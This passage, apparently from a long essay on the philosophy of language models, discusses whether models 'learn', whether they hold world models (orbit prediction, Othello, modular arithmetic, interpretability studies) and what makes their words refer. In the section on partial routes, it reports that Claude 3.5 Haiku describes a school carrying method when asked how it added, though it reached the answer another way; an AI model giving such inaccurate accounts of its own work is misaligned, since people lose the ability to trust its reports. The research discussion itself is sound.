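If the lawyers in these cases stopped saying "learn", they could still ask whether the company copied the books, whether it obtained them lawfully, how much of the text someone could recover from the model, how much of it reaches ordinary users, and whether the model's output reduces the authors' sales. These questions cover most of what the judges argued about, and none requires a view on whether machines learn.

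The word matters in legal argument because copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas in the book. A lawyer who says that a model "learned" from a novel may mean that it took only general patterns, which nobody owns. That claim is reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from measurements, which gave very different results for Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim*. Sag argues that memorised text matters for fair use only if it appears in the output users receive.

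Even if we drop the word "learning", one question remains that seems to be about words. The law professor Mark Lemley, who has represented Meta and Stability AI, told Reisner that he wasn't sure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or is a set of instructions for making one on request. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1908, when it decided that a roll of punched paper for a player piano was not a copy of the sheet music because people couldn't read the music from it. Nobody disagreed about where the holes were or which tune the roll played. Congress gave composers a right to payment for such rolls the next year, and later changed the law so that a copy could be something people can perceive only with a machine. Legislators could settle Lemley's question for model weights in the same way, by deciding what they want the law to protect.

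### What would settle the point

Researchers could test how far the comparison with animals holds by looking at effects that the shared equation doesn't predict. If a bell stops bringing food, a dog gradually stops responding to it, and by Rescorla and Wagner's rule the strength of its expectation falls towards zero. Yet the response often comes back after a rest, so the dog must have kept something that is lost under the rule. If networks trained on similar sequences showed the same recovery, and the same pattern of forgetting and relearning, without anyone building it in, the case that they learn as animals do would be stronger. If networks and animals share only the error term, "learning" is still literal when said of a network, but only in the thin sense.

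The complaint that the word misleads people should be tested on people. In 2024 Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two colleagues showed about 950 people descriptions of AI products with and without human-like wording, and found that people did not trust the human-like versions more overall. But trusting a product is different from making the inferences at issue here. Researchers could tell one group of readers that a model "learned from" a novel and another that a company "adjusted the model to predict" it. They could then ask both groups whether the model might contain the text, whether it will remember a correction the next day, and who decided to use the book. If the first group made more mistakes, the word would be misleading them, even if training is literally a kind of learning.

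## Can a system predict well without a model of its subject?

One pupil may memorize a page of sums while another learns to add, and both may get full marks on a test taken from that page. People who argue about language models often disagree over which pupil a model resembles. Some think a system can predict text about medicine well only if it contains a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how the parts of a subject depend on one another and that guides the system's output. Others think it can predict well without one.

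### Block's machine

Ned Block's conversation machine shows that a system could in principle converse sensibly without a world model. Block imagines that programmers have written down every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. After each remark from the interrogator, the machine picks a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line from it. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers.

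Nobody could build Block's machine. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, which implies roughly $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, sensible texts of a thousand characters. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so no real system converses well on every subject by looking up stored replies. This doesn't affect Block's argument, because he wanted only to refute the view that intelligence consists in a capacity to reply sensibly.

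Block's machine also never has to handle a new case, because the programmers have already dealt with every one. A real system has to answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance.

### Ten missing sums

Addition modulo 10 means adding two digits and keeping only the last digit of the result, so 7 + 8 gives 5. There are 100 such sums, and each answer is one of ten digits, which takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits to record. A table of all the answers therefore takes about 332 bits. In Python, the rule is `(a+b)%10`, which is eight characters, or 64 bits.

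If we withhold ten of the sums, a program that holds a table of the other 90 can only pick a digit at random for each missing sum, so it will get about one of the ten right. A program that holds the rule will get all ten. A program that holds only part of the rule, such as `(a+b)%2`, can work out only whether each answer is odd or even. That leaves five possible digits for each sum, so it will get about two right.

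In 1978 the engineer Jorma Rissanen proposed a way to compare such programs. To describe some data $D$ with the help of a model $M$, we need

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

bits, where $L(M)$ is the length of the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of whatever we must add to recover the data exactly. Rissanen's advice was to prefer the model that makes the total smallest.

| Program | Bits for the model | Bits still needed for the 100 answers | Total | Expected score on ten missing sums |
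|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, only a list | 0 | 332 | 332 | 1 |
| Odd or even | 56 | 232 | 288 | 2 |
| The full rule | 64 | 0 | 64 | 10 |

A model that predicts the data better also compresses it better, because the more probable it makes the right answers, the fewer bits we have to add to specify them. For a language model, $L(D \mid M)$ is the total training loss in bits. We also have to count $L(M)$, the length of the model's description, because otherwise we could put the whole table inside the model and claim that the data took no bits to encode.

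A system can compress its data well without having found the rules of its subject. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Brahe's observations to three laws of planetary motion. A clever stenographer could instead have rewritten the records in shorthand, with abbreviations for recurring terms. The stenographer's book would be much shorter than Brahe's, but it would add nothing to anyone's understanding of the planets.

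The abbreviations would probably shorten next year's records too, because Brahe would keep writing "Mars" often. But they wouldn't help anyone work out where Mars was going to be, as Kepler's laws would, because they exploit a regularity in how Brahe wrote rather than in how planets move. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is only the "shadow" of understanding. Someone who has a model of how things in a domain are related can predict more of it, and doesn't need to store what they can predict.

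Text about any subject contains regularities of both kinds. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality" behind it. His example is the end of a detective story, where the next word is the culprit's name. A model that always answered "the butler" would have learned something about detective stories without learning anything about this crime. Sutskever thinks such shortcuts eventually stop improving predictions, and that a model can then improve only by following the clues. The 100 sums support him in one respect, since the full rule predicts better than any partial one. But they are unusually simple, because one very short rule covers all of them. Real subjects may have no such rule, or a system may be able to predict well with the wrong one.

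### Orbits without gravity

Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be without using the idea of force. Newton's law of gravitation explains why the orbits have the shapes Kepler found, and it also applies to falling apples and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

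Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They then trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position, using the same design and training method as a small language model. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet would stay where it was.

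The researchers next trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. A system that already used Newton's law to predict orbits should have needed very little help, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

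The network predicted forces poorly. In a larger version of the experiment with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's forces in each of five samples. The five formulas were all different and all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance, and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. When the researchers gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

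They also ran a smaller test on three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions with ten of the force values and had to fill in the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could surely have produced Newton's law if asked, but they mostly failed to apply it here.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for the orbit network's failure. Vafa's group had cut each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens started training as random vectors, so nothing initially marked neighbouring positions as close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned only a blurred map of space, on which a circular orbit became four fuzzy clumps. The network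 therefore couldn't measure distances accurately enough to use a law that depends on them.

When Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data to stop small errors from building up, their networks learned something much more orderly. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal states, but could read the force less well. With only two, they could read the force better than the dimensions.

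Simple physics explains most of this. Over a short time $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is roughly

$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{before}} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend that gravity causes. The acceleration $\vec a$ is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that has only two positions must compute something very close to the force. A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and follow it.

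The networks with longer histories also predicted better, because a curve fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than a force estimated from two. If Liu and colleagues are right, training a network to predict orbits well can lead it away from a Newtonian model. Their evidence is incomplete, because a quantity can be readable from a network's states without the network using it. But their results make it misleading to say that an orbit predictor has no model of its subject. Like Kepler, the long-history networks seem to have had a good model of orbits and a poor one of gravity.

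A system can also give wrong answers even though it has a good model of its subject. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turns taken by Manhattan taxis. It nearly always produced legal turns, but the street map implied by its routes contained impossible streets, and it did badly when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the true map. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* reports that Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague have since found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the network. On long routes and detours, the network's signal for the taxi's position was too weak, so noise could cause the network to place the taxi at the wrong intersection.

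### Board games and clock arithmetic

The first well-known evidence that a network trained like a language model can build a world model came from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could work out from its internal states which squares held black and white discs. When they altered those states to match a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. So the network was using information about the board to predict moves.

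In 2024 another group found that a network of this kind worked out the board using many narrow rules. Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello networks further to output the board directly. The resulting boards often contained mistakes, but frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks seemed to recover just enough of the board to choose a legal move, which was all they had originally been trained to do. Their training on moves still helped with new tasks. In the most direct comparison, a network first trained to predict moves correctly identified which player had more discs 96% of the time, against 75% for an identical network without that training.

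A network that did clock arithmetic gave a clearer result. Researchers at OpenAI trained small networks on some of the sums in a larger version of the modular addition table above. The networks first memorised the examples and failed on the sums left out of training. According to *A Polyphonic Conception*, one researcher then left a network training while on holiday and returned to find that it got the missing sums right.

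In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a network trained on modular addition had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. With modulus 10, for example, each step is 36°, so 7 is 252° and 8 is 288°, which add up to 540°. Dropping a full turn of 360° is the same as subtracting 10, and it leaves 180°, which represents 5.

The network then has to convert the angle back to a number. It gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of

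$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{10}\right)$$

which equals 1 for the right answer. On the ordinary circle, where $k = 1$, the neighbouring answers 4 and 6 score 0.81, so a little noise could lead to a mistake. On a circle that turns three times as fast, where $k = 3$, they score only −0.31, but 2 and 8 now score 0.81. If the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 0.5. Nanda's network, which worked with modulus 113, combined about five speeds in this way.

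The training data contained nothing about circles, and a table would have fitted the examples equally well. Nanda's group traced the change to a part of the training procedure that penalised large weights. Memorising thousands of separate answers required larger weights than the circular method did, so the rule incurred a smaller penalty than the table. The penalty worked roughly like the term $L(M)$.

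### Preeclampsia in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These networks were tiny, and each had a single task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot. Most individual neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers can then graph which features activated which others on the way to an answer, and test the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model.

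One of their cases resembles the doctor's. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances". This is a good answer because the findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight.

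The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but in the graph, the listed symptoms activated features for it, which in turn activated features for its other signs. A model that relied only on which words tend to occur together might have gone straight from the listed symptoms to the missing one. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first suggestion changed to "decreased appetite", a sign of the bile duct disorder.

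This is close to the evidence that Titus asked for, since the researchers found a state that matched a meaningful step, changed it and got an effect that made medical sense. A simpler test on the same model gave a similar result. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) reports a very similar two-step process in another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

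But the preeclampsia result comes from one prompt and reveals connections between one disease and a few of its signs, so it gives no reason to trust the model about kidney stones. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are the successes. The second network also imitates the first imperfectly, so its graphs are hypotheses until someone tests them on the original.

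### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

A mechanism that works for many questions is better evidence of a general rule. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. This was unexpected, because earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggested that the model would move six places round it.

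To show this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model got a question about months wrong, it had often done the addition correctly. When asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, it could reach 30 but fail to turn that into June.

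Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the *other* neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons use circles again, this time with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model's answers drifted towards neighbouring months with the wrong parity.

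The model also uses the same neurons for weekdays and hours. One adder for four kinds of question takes up less room than four separate ones, which is what the formula would lead us to expect. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. They didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February. Most of its mistakes occur when the answer has to pass the end of the year, so it seems to add more reliably than it converts sums to months.

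### Partial routes to one answer

According to *A Polyphonic Conception*, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two calculations. One set of features estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Neither would be much use alone, since the first is too imprecise and the second fits every tenth number. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the way it reached the answer.

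Someone who found either route first might have concluded that the model was only using a crude shortcut. *A Polyphonic Conception* calls this inference the heuristic exclusion fallacy, because a rough rule can be part of a reliable method when other rules make up for what it lacks. The odd-or-even program in the table of sums scored two out of ten. If another program could reliably give the answer's remainder after division by 5, the two together would get every sum right.

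The same paper calls this general condition "polyphony", in which many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. It compares a language model to a jury with nobody in charge, whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. The final verdict may be sound even though no juror ever understood the whole case.

It also cites evidence that a model can contain several separate mechanisms for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, gave GPT-2 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They looked for a circuit, a small set of the network's connections that can do the task when all the others are switched off. They then searched again while penalising any connection they had already used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections,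 with 96 in common. Both gave the right answer every time. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

This doesn't establish that GPT-2 has 20 methods of finding Mary. Chen and colleagues found that three of the 11 shared connections were enough to do the task with 87% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full network made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. This suggests that the circuits depended on a common core more than their small overlap implies. When all three were excluded, the researchers could find good circuits only by treating two sentence patterns as separate tasks.

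In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and the researchers could exchange internal states between the two without harming performance. They concluded that the circuits reflected the same computation. Similarly, two editors who each cut a paragraph to its shortest intelligible form may keep different words but preserve the same point. As a check, the researchers also trained networks that did use two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

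How much circuits appear to overlap also depends on which parts are counted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in several models. When it counted large components, the circuits for a logic task and the "John and Mary" task were identical in one comparison. When it counted individual neurons, no two tasks' circuits shared more than about an eighth of their neurons. So the evidence for polyphony is strong where researchers have watched partial routes combine, as in 36 + 59, and weaker where they have only found different-looking circuits for one task.

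### Brittleness and recent results

Most people who use a model can't look inside it, so they have to judge it by what it does. Mitchell and Krakauer gave the standard behavioural argument against world models, which is that language models are brittle. The models make unpredictable mistakes and fail when a problem changes in a way that shouldn't matter. A person who understands addition can still add when a word problem is about pears instead of apples.

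A system's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the right method if it is made of many competing mechanisms. Language models are more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and edible fruits than a valid one that says all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions. Researchers found a mechanism that correctly identified whether such arguments were valid, but it could be outweighed by others that responded to how plausible the sentences were. In a test on matching brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100%. Users would have been right not to rely on the original answers, but the failures didn't show that the models lacked the right method.

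A system's good performance can also be misleading. One group trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable, and it did well. But it had learned to associate certain actors' names with good or bad reviews, and changing the name often reversed its judgement.

Language models can now solve some problems they haven't seen before. In 2025 Google's Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad on newly set problems, whose solutions it couldn't have memorised.

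That result rules out a lookup table and makes it very hard to believe that such systems only recombine familiar phrases. It is weaker evidence about how they do produce their answers. A system that can write many attempts and check each one reliably may reach a correct proof with a collection of partial methods. Success also depends partly on how much a model can reason before it answers, so one score can't separate what the model has learned from the test conditions.

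Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the earlier paper with Krakauer, now puts more emphasis on how people test these systems. In the Quanta Magazine podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends adapting methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they reached an answer.

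A cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed that he could calculate. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions to which they didn't know the answers, and Hans began to fail. He had been watching for tiny movements that questioners made when he reached the right number, so he had a good model of people's posture rather than of arithmetic. Pfungst discovered this by creating a situation in which calculating and watching the questioner would lead to different answers. More sums of the usual kind would only have added to Hans's record of correct answers.

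### What would settle it

The same approach could settle, within limits, whether a particular model has a world model of a particular subject. A hospital that wanted to test this for preeclampsia could begin with pairs of cases that have nearly the same wording but different diagnoses. Preeclampsia almost never occurs before the twentieth week of pregnancy, so changing "30 weeks" to "10 weeks" in the prompt should change the model's diagnosis. Rewriting the original case in a patient's own untidy words should not. A model that relied on familiar medical phrases would tend to still diagnose preeclampsia at 10 weeks and to miss it in the patient's wording.

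If the model passed, researchers could look for the internal states responsible and change them. Suppressing the features for preeclampsia should change the model's answers about urine tests, drugs to prevent seizures and early delivery together, but not its answers about a broken wrist. If nothing changed, the model might be producing the same answers another way, and researchers would have to check for this before drawing a conclusion. They would also need to repeat the test on many patient cases, because features that control the answer in one case may be inactive in another.

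Vafa's method adds a check that doesn't require examining the model's internals. The researchers could briefly train the model on a new task that depends on the same facts, such as predicting which patients will need intensive care. If the model already represented the disease well, it should learn from few examples and extend what it learned to the right patients.

A language model might represent preeclampsia late in pregnancy well, its rarer forms poorly, and its effects on patients' lives not at all. People who agreed on all the findings could still disagree about how much structure counts as a "world model", as they might about whether Kepler had a model of the solar system, but they would only be disagreeing about what the term means. A failure to find any structure would be harder to interpret, because current methods explain only a minority of answers, even in models that do well.

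These tests don't bear directly on whether a model is conscious, because they establish only how its states depend on one another and on its subject. Nanda's network has an excellent internal model of addition modulo 113, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything when it adds. A person can also feel a migraine without knowing what causes it or when it will stop.

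## What makes a model's words or states about anything?

If a network learns to add modulo 12 by arranging numbers in circles, those circles match hours, months and the twelve notes of an octave equally well, because all three follow the same arithmetic. A matching structure helps to explain how a system gets its answers right, but it doesn't determine what the system's states are about, or whether they are about anything.

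A theory of content is an account of what makes a word, a thought or an internal state about one thing and not another. Philosophers have several such theories. People who agree about how language models work often disagree about whether a model's words or states are about anything, because they hold different theories.

Suppose a student asks a model where Plato's most famous pupil came from, and the model correctly answers, "Aristotle was born in Stagira." The word "Aristotle" might be about the philosopher even if none of the model's internal states are. Each theory therefore needs to cover both the word and those states.

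### The history of a name

Many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whoever best fits what the speaker believes about its bearer. Saul Kripke attacked this view in lectures in 1970. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) explains his attack with an imaginary logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", his belief fits Gödel, but he has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

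Kripke explained such cases by the history of the name. Someone gives a person a name, and speakers then pass it on. A chain of this kind runs from a model's training text back through English, Latin and Greek writers to people who knew Aristotle. Hilary Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. A speaker who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she relies on people who can tell them apart.

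Mandelkern and Linzen think this undermines the complaint that models receive only strings of symbols. The strings have a history that connects them with Aristotle, and a model doesn't need access to that history any more than Luke does. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers who share the name.

The main obstacle to a model's words being about anything is intention. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new use. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models can't have the right kinds of intentions, and that deference to human speakers can't take their place. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against making the required intentions too demanding, since small children use names successfully without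 a clear idea of a speech community.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they don't need them to refer. In Koch's view, Kripke's requirement exists only to ensure that a new speaker carries on the old use of a name. People's intentions matter because they are free to use the name differently. A model carries on the old use because its developers designed it to use words as its training text does. Mitchell Green objected that models don't use words exactly as people do, because they work with vectors and can't look at a red beach ball. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that a system can continue a practice by a different mechanism, and that people don't have to recognise what they name either.

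According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the requirement of intention and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, by contrast, argues that a model's uses of names are not connected to the chains that pass on reference, but that its outputs can still be true or false.

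Names shared by several people are a problem for Koch. The training text also mentions Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate, who came from Smyrna. If a model writes "Aristotle was born in Smyrna", the sentence could be a mistake about the philosopher or a fact about Onassis. We would ask a human speaker whom she meant, but Koch can't appeal to what the model meant and would have to find the answer in the rest of the conversation or in the texts that shaped the output.

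Even if Koch is right that the words refer, the model itself may or may not refer to anyone. A photocopied biography of Aristotle also contains words that refer to him, but the photocopier isn't thinking of him.

### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Ruth Millikan built a theory of content on this idea in 1984. On her theory, a state in a frog's brain that makes it snap at passing flies is about the kind of thing that made the state useful to the frog's ancestors. A bee sometimes sets the state off too, so the state can be wrong. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about "a fly or a bee", and the frog could never be mistaken.

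Words can have functions of this sort too. People kept repeating "Aristotle" because it helped them direct one another's thoughts to Aristotle. A model's output continues that practice, so the word plausibly keeps its function whatever happens inside the model.

The function of an internal state is harder to identify. Training preserves states that improve the model's predictions, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that this gives them functions concerning text, not the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later training can give states functions concerning the world. If raters prefer "Stagira" to "Athens" as Aristotle's birthplace because it is true, the states that led to "Stagira" persist partly because Aristotle was born there. Millière and Buckner note that cameras and robot bodies would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world.

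Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks later training mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely as they were. He points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with meaning before developers added this step. Researchers can measure how much the states change, but a state can acquire a function without changing, just as natural selection can preserve an organ that already works. It matters more whether the reward depended on the truth and whether the state helped to earn it. Raters often reward an answer that merely sounds right, so the case for such a function is stronger when someone checks the answers during training.

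The theory implies that two identical models could differ in whether their states are about anything. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a finished chatbot. The resulting model would write the same sentence about Aristotle, but its states would have no function, because nothing had selected them. Donald Davidson raised the same problem for people in 1987 by imagining that lightning struck a swamp and accidentally created an exact copy of him. Millikan accepts that such a copy would at first have no thoughts about anything, but many philosophers find that unbelievable.

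### A word's place among other words

According to conceptual role theories, a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words and thoughts. Someone who understands "Aristotle was born in Stagira" should be ready to conclude that he was not born in Athens and that Stagira existed in his lifetime. Ned Block developed a theory of this kind in 1986, and in 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied one to language models. They note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Its meaning comes from its place among related concepts, and text contains much evidence about how concepts are related.

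Current models draw most ordinary inferences about Aristotle correctly, though earlier ones had strange gaps. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. On a conceptual role theory, a model with such a gap would still grasp the name, though incompletely.

Connections between words do not seem enough to determine what the words refer to. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets drew the same inferences with the word "water", yet they were talking about different liquids. Similarly, people on a distant planet might say the same things about their own Aristotle, from their own Stagira, and be talking about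 a different man. Most defenders of the theory that words get their meaning from such connections therefore add a causal connection with the world, and Block's own version included perception and action. A model that reads only text has little of either, while one with a camera and tools has more.

Millière and Buckner also suggest that a model that had learned which sentences tend to occur together might only imitate the role that gives a word its meaning, since inferences, unlike correlations, can be justified or unjustified. Answering this doubt would require examining how the model gets from one sentence to the next.

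### The intentional stance and Marion Starlight

Someone playing chess against a computer could in theory predict its moves from the physics of its circuits, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it treats a system as a rational agent and works out what such an agent would do, given its beliefs and desires. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained this way.

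If a model says Aristotle was born in Stagira, corrects someone who says "Athens" and recommends northern Greece to a tourist following in his footsteps, it is behaving as if it believed he was born there. But it may give another answer if someone words the question differently, and Millière and Buckner report that Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein regard such instability as a reason to doubt that models have settled beliefs. Freire and colleagues add that even a perfectly consistent conversation wouldn't show that the model has a mind, because better performance might only strengthen the illusion of one. An interpretationist would answer that if attributing a mind to the model explained everything it did, and would do in other circumstances, no further fact could make the attribution an illusion.

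Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by seeing how far one can go without attributing anything mental to a model. They defend "bibliotechnism", the view that a model is a technology for passing on human writing, like a printing press. This view has to explain how the new sentences that models write can mean anything. If a program copied single words at random from a library and happened to produce "Aristotle was born in Stagira", each word would mean something, as a photocopied word does, but the sentence as a whole would be a fluke and mean nothing. A modern model is different because its output depends on whether its training text made sense. If it had been trained on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model's new sentences can derive their meaning from human writing as whole sentences,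 not just word by word.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the name couldn't have inherited that reference from the training text.

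Perhaps the name got its reference from human intentions somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- *The people who rated outputs.* They expect that a model without such training could also do the task.
- *The developers.* One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the name referred only when the chatbot wrote it.
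- *The user.* A random program might happen to produce the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* They think this is the most promising suggestion, but a reader could make equally good sense of a sentence that the wind had written in sand.

It would be simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. If interpretationism is true, the success of that explanation is evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretationism is true, only that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have such states. Suppose someone gives it a 30% chance. If it is true, she thinks these cases raise the probability that models have intentions from 0.4 to 0.8. If it is false, she leaves that probability at 0.1. Her overall confidence then rises from 0.19 to

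$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31.$$

The example is weaker than it looks, because most of the facts about Marion Starlight also fit Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and died on the same day. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described a similar problem in 2023, using a game of twenty questions. A chatbot can say it has thought of an object and answer every question consistently, but if the user regenerates the final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, because it never settled on one. Researchers could test the Marion Starlight example in the same way, by repeatedly asking for the real name from the same point in the conversation. If the answers varied, it would be hard to argue that the model had meant one man all along. A reasoning model can avoid the problem by writing down its choice in its reasoning before it describes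 anyone.

There may also be an explanation that doesn't involve intentions. Kripke accepted that people can introduce a name for whoever fits a description, and Koch thinks a model could do this in principle. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the facts in the text, provided those facts single someone out.

### Experience

Some philosophers think that causes, functions and behaviour always leave open what a thought is about. W. V. Quine's example is a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Every rabbit has parts, so both translations fit what causes people to use the word. Yet a person who thinks about a rabbit seems to know that she is not thinking about a rabbit part. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that conscious experience is itself about things in this way, and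 philosophers who agree with them hold that all original intentionality comes from experience.

On this theory, the model's sentence can still have derived intentionality, because conscious people wrote the training text and conscious people read the answer. Whether anything inside the model is about Aristotle depends on whether the model has experiences, which nobody knows how to establish.

The theory has trouble with beliefs a person isn't currently thinking about, such as a sleeping surgeon's beliefs about anatomy. Defenders can reply that these beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts they would produce if the surgeon woke up. Twin Earth is also a problem, because two people could have exactly the same experiences on the two planets and still be thinking about different liquids. Defenders usually answer that experience supplies one kind of content and a person's surroundings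 supply another.

| Theory | What it requires | Verdict on the model | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-historical | A chain of use that leads back to Aristotle | The word probably refers to him, but this doesn't show that the model has thoughts about him | Passing on a name may require an intention |
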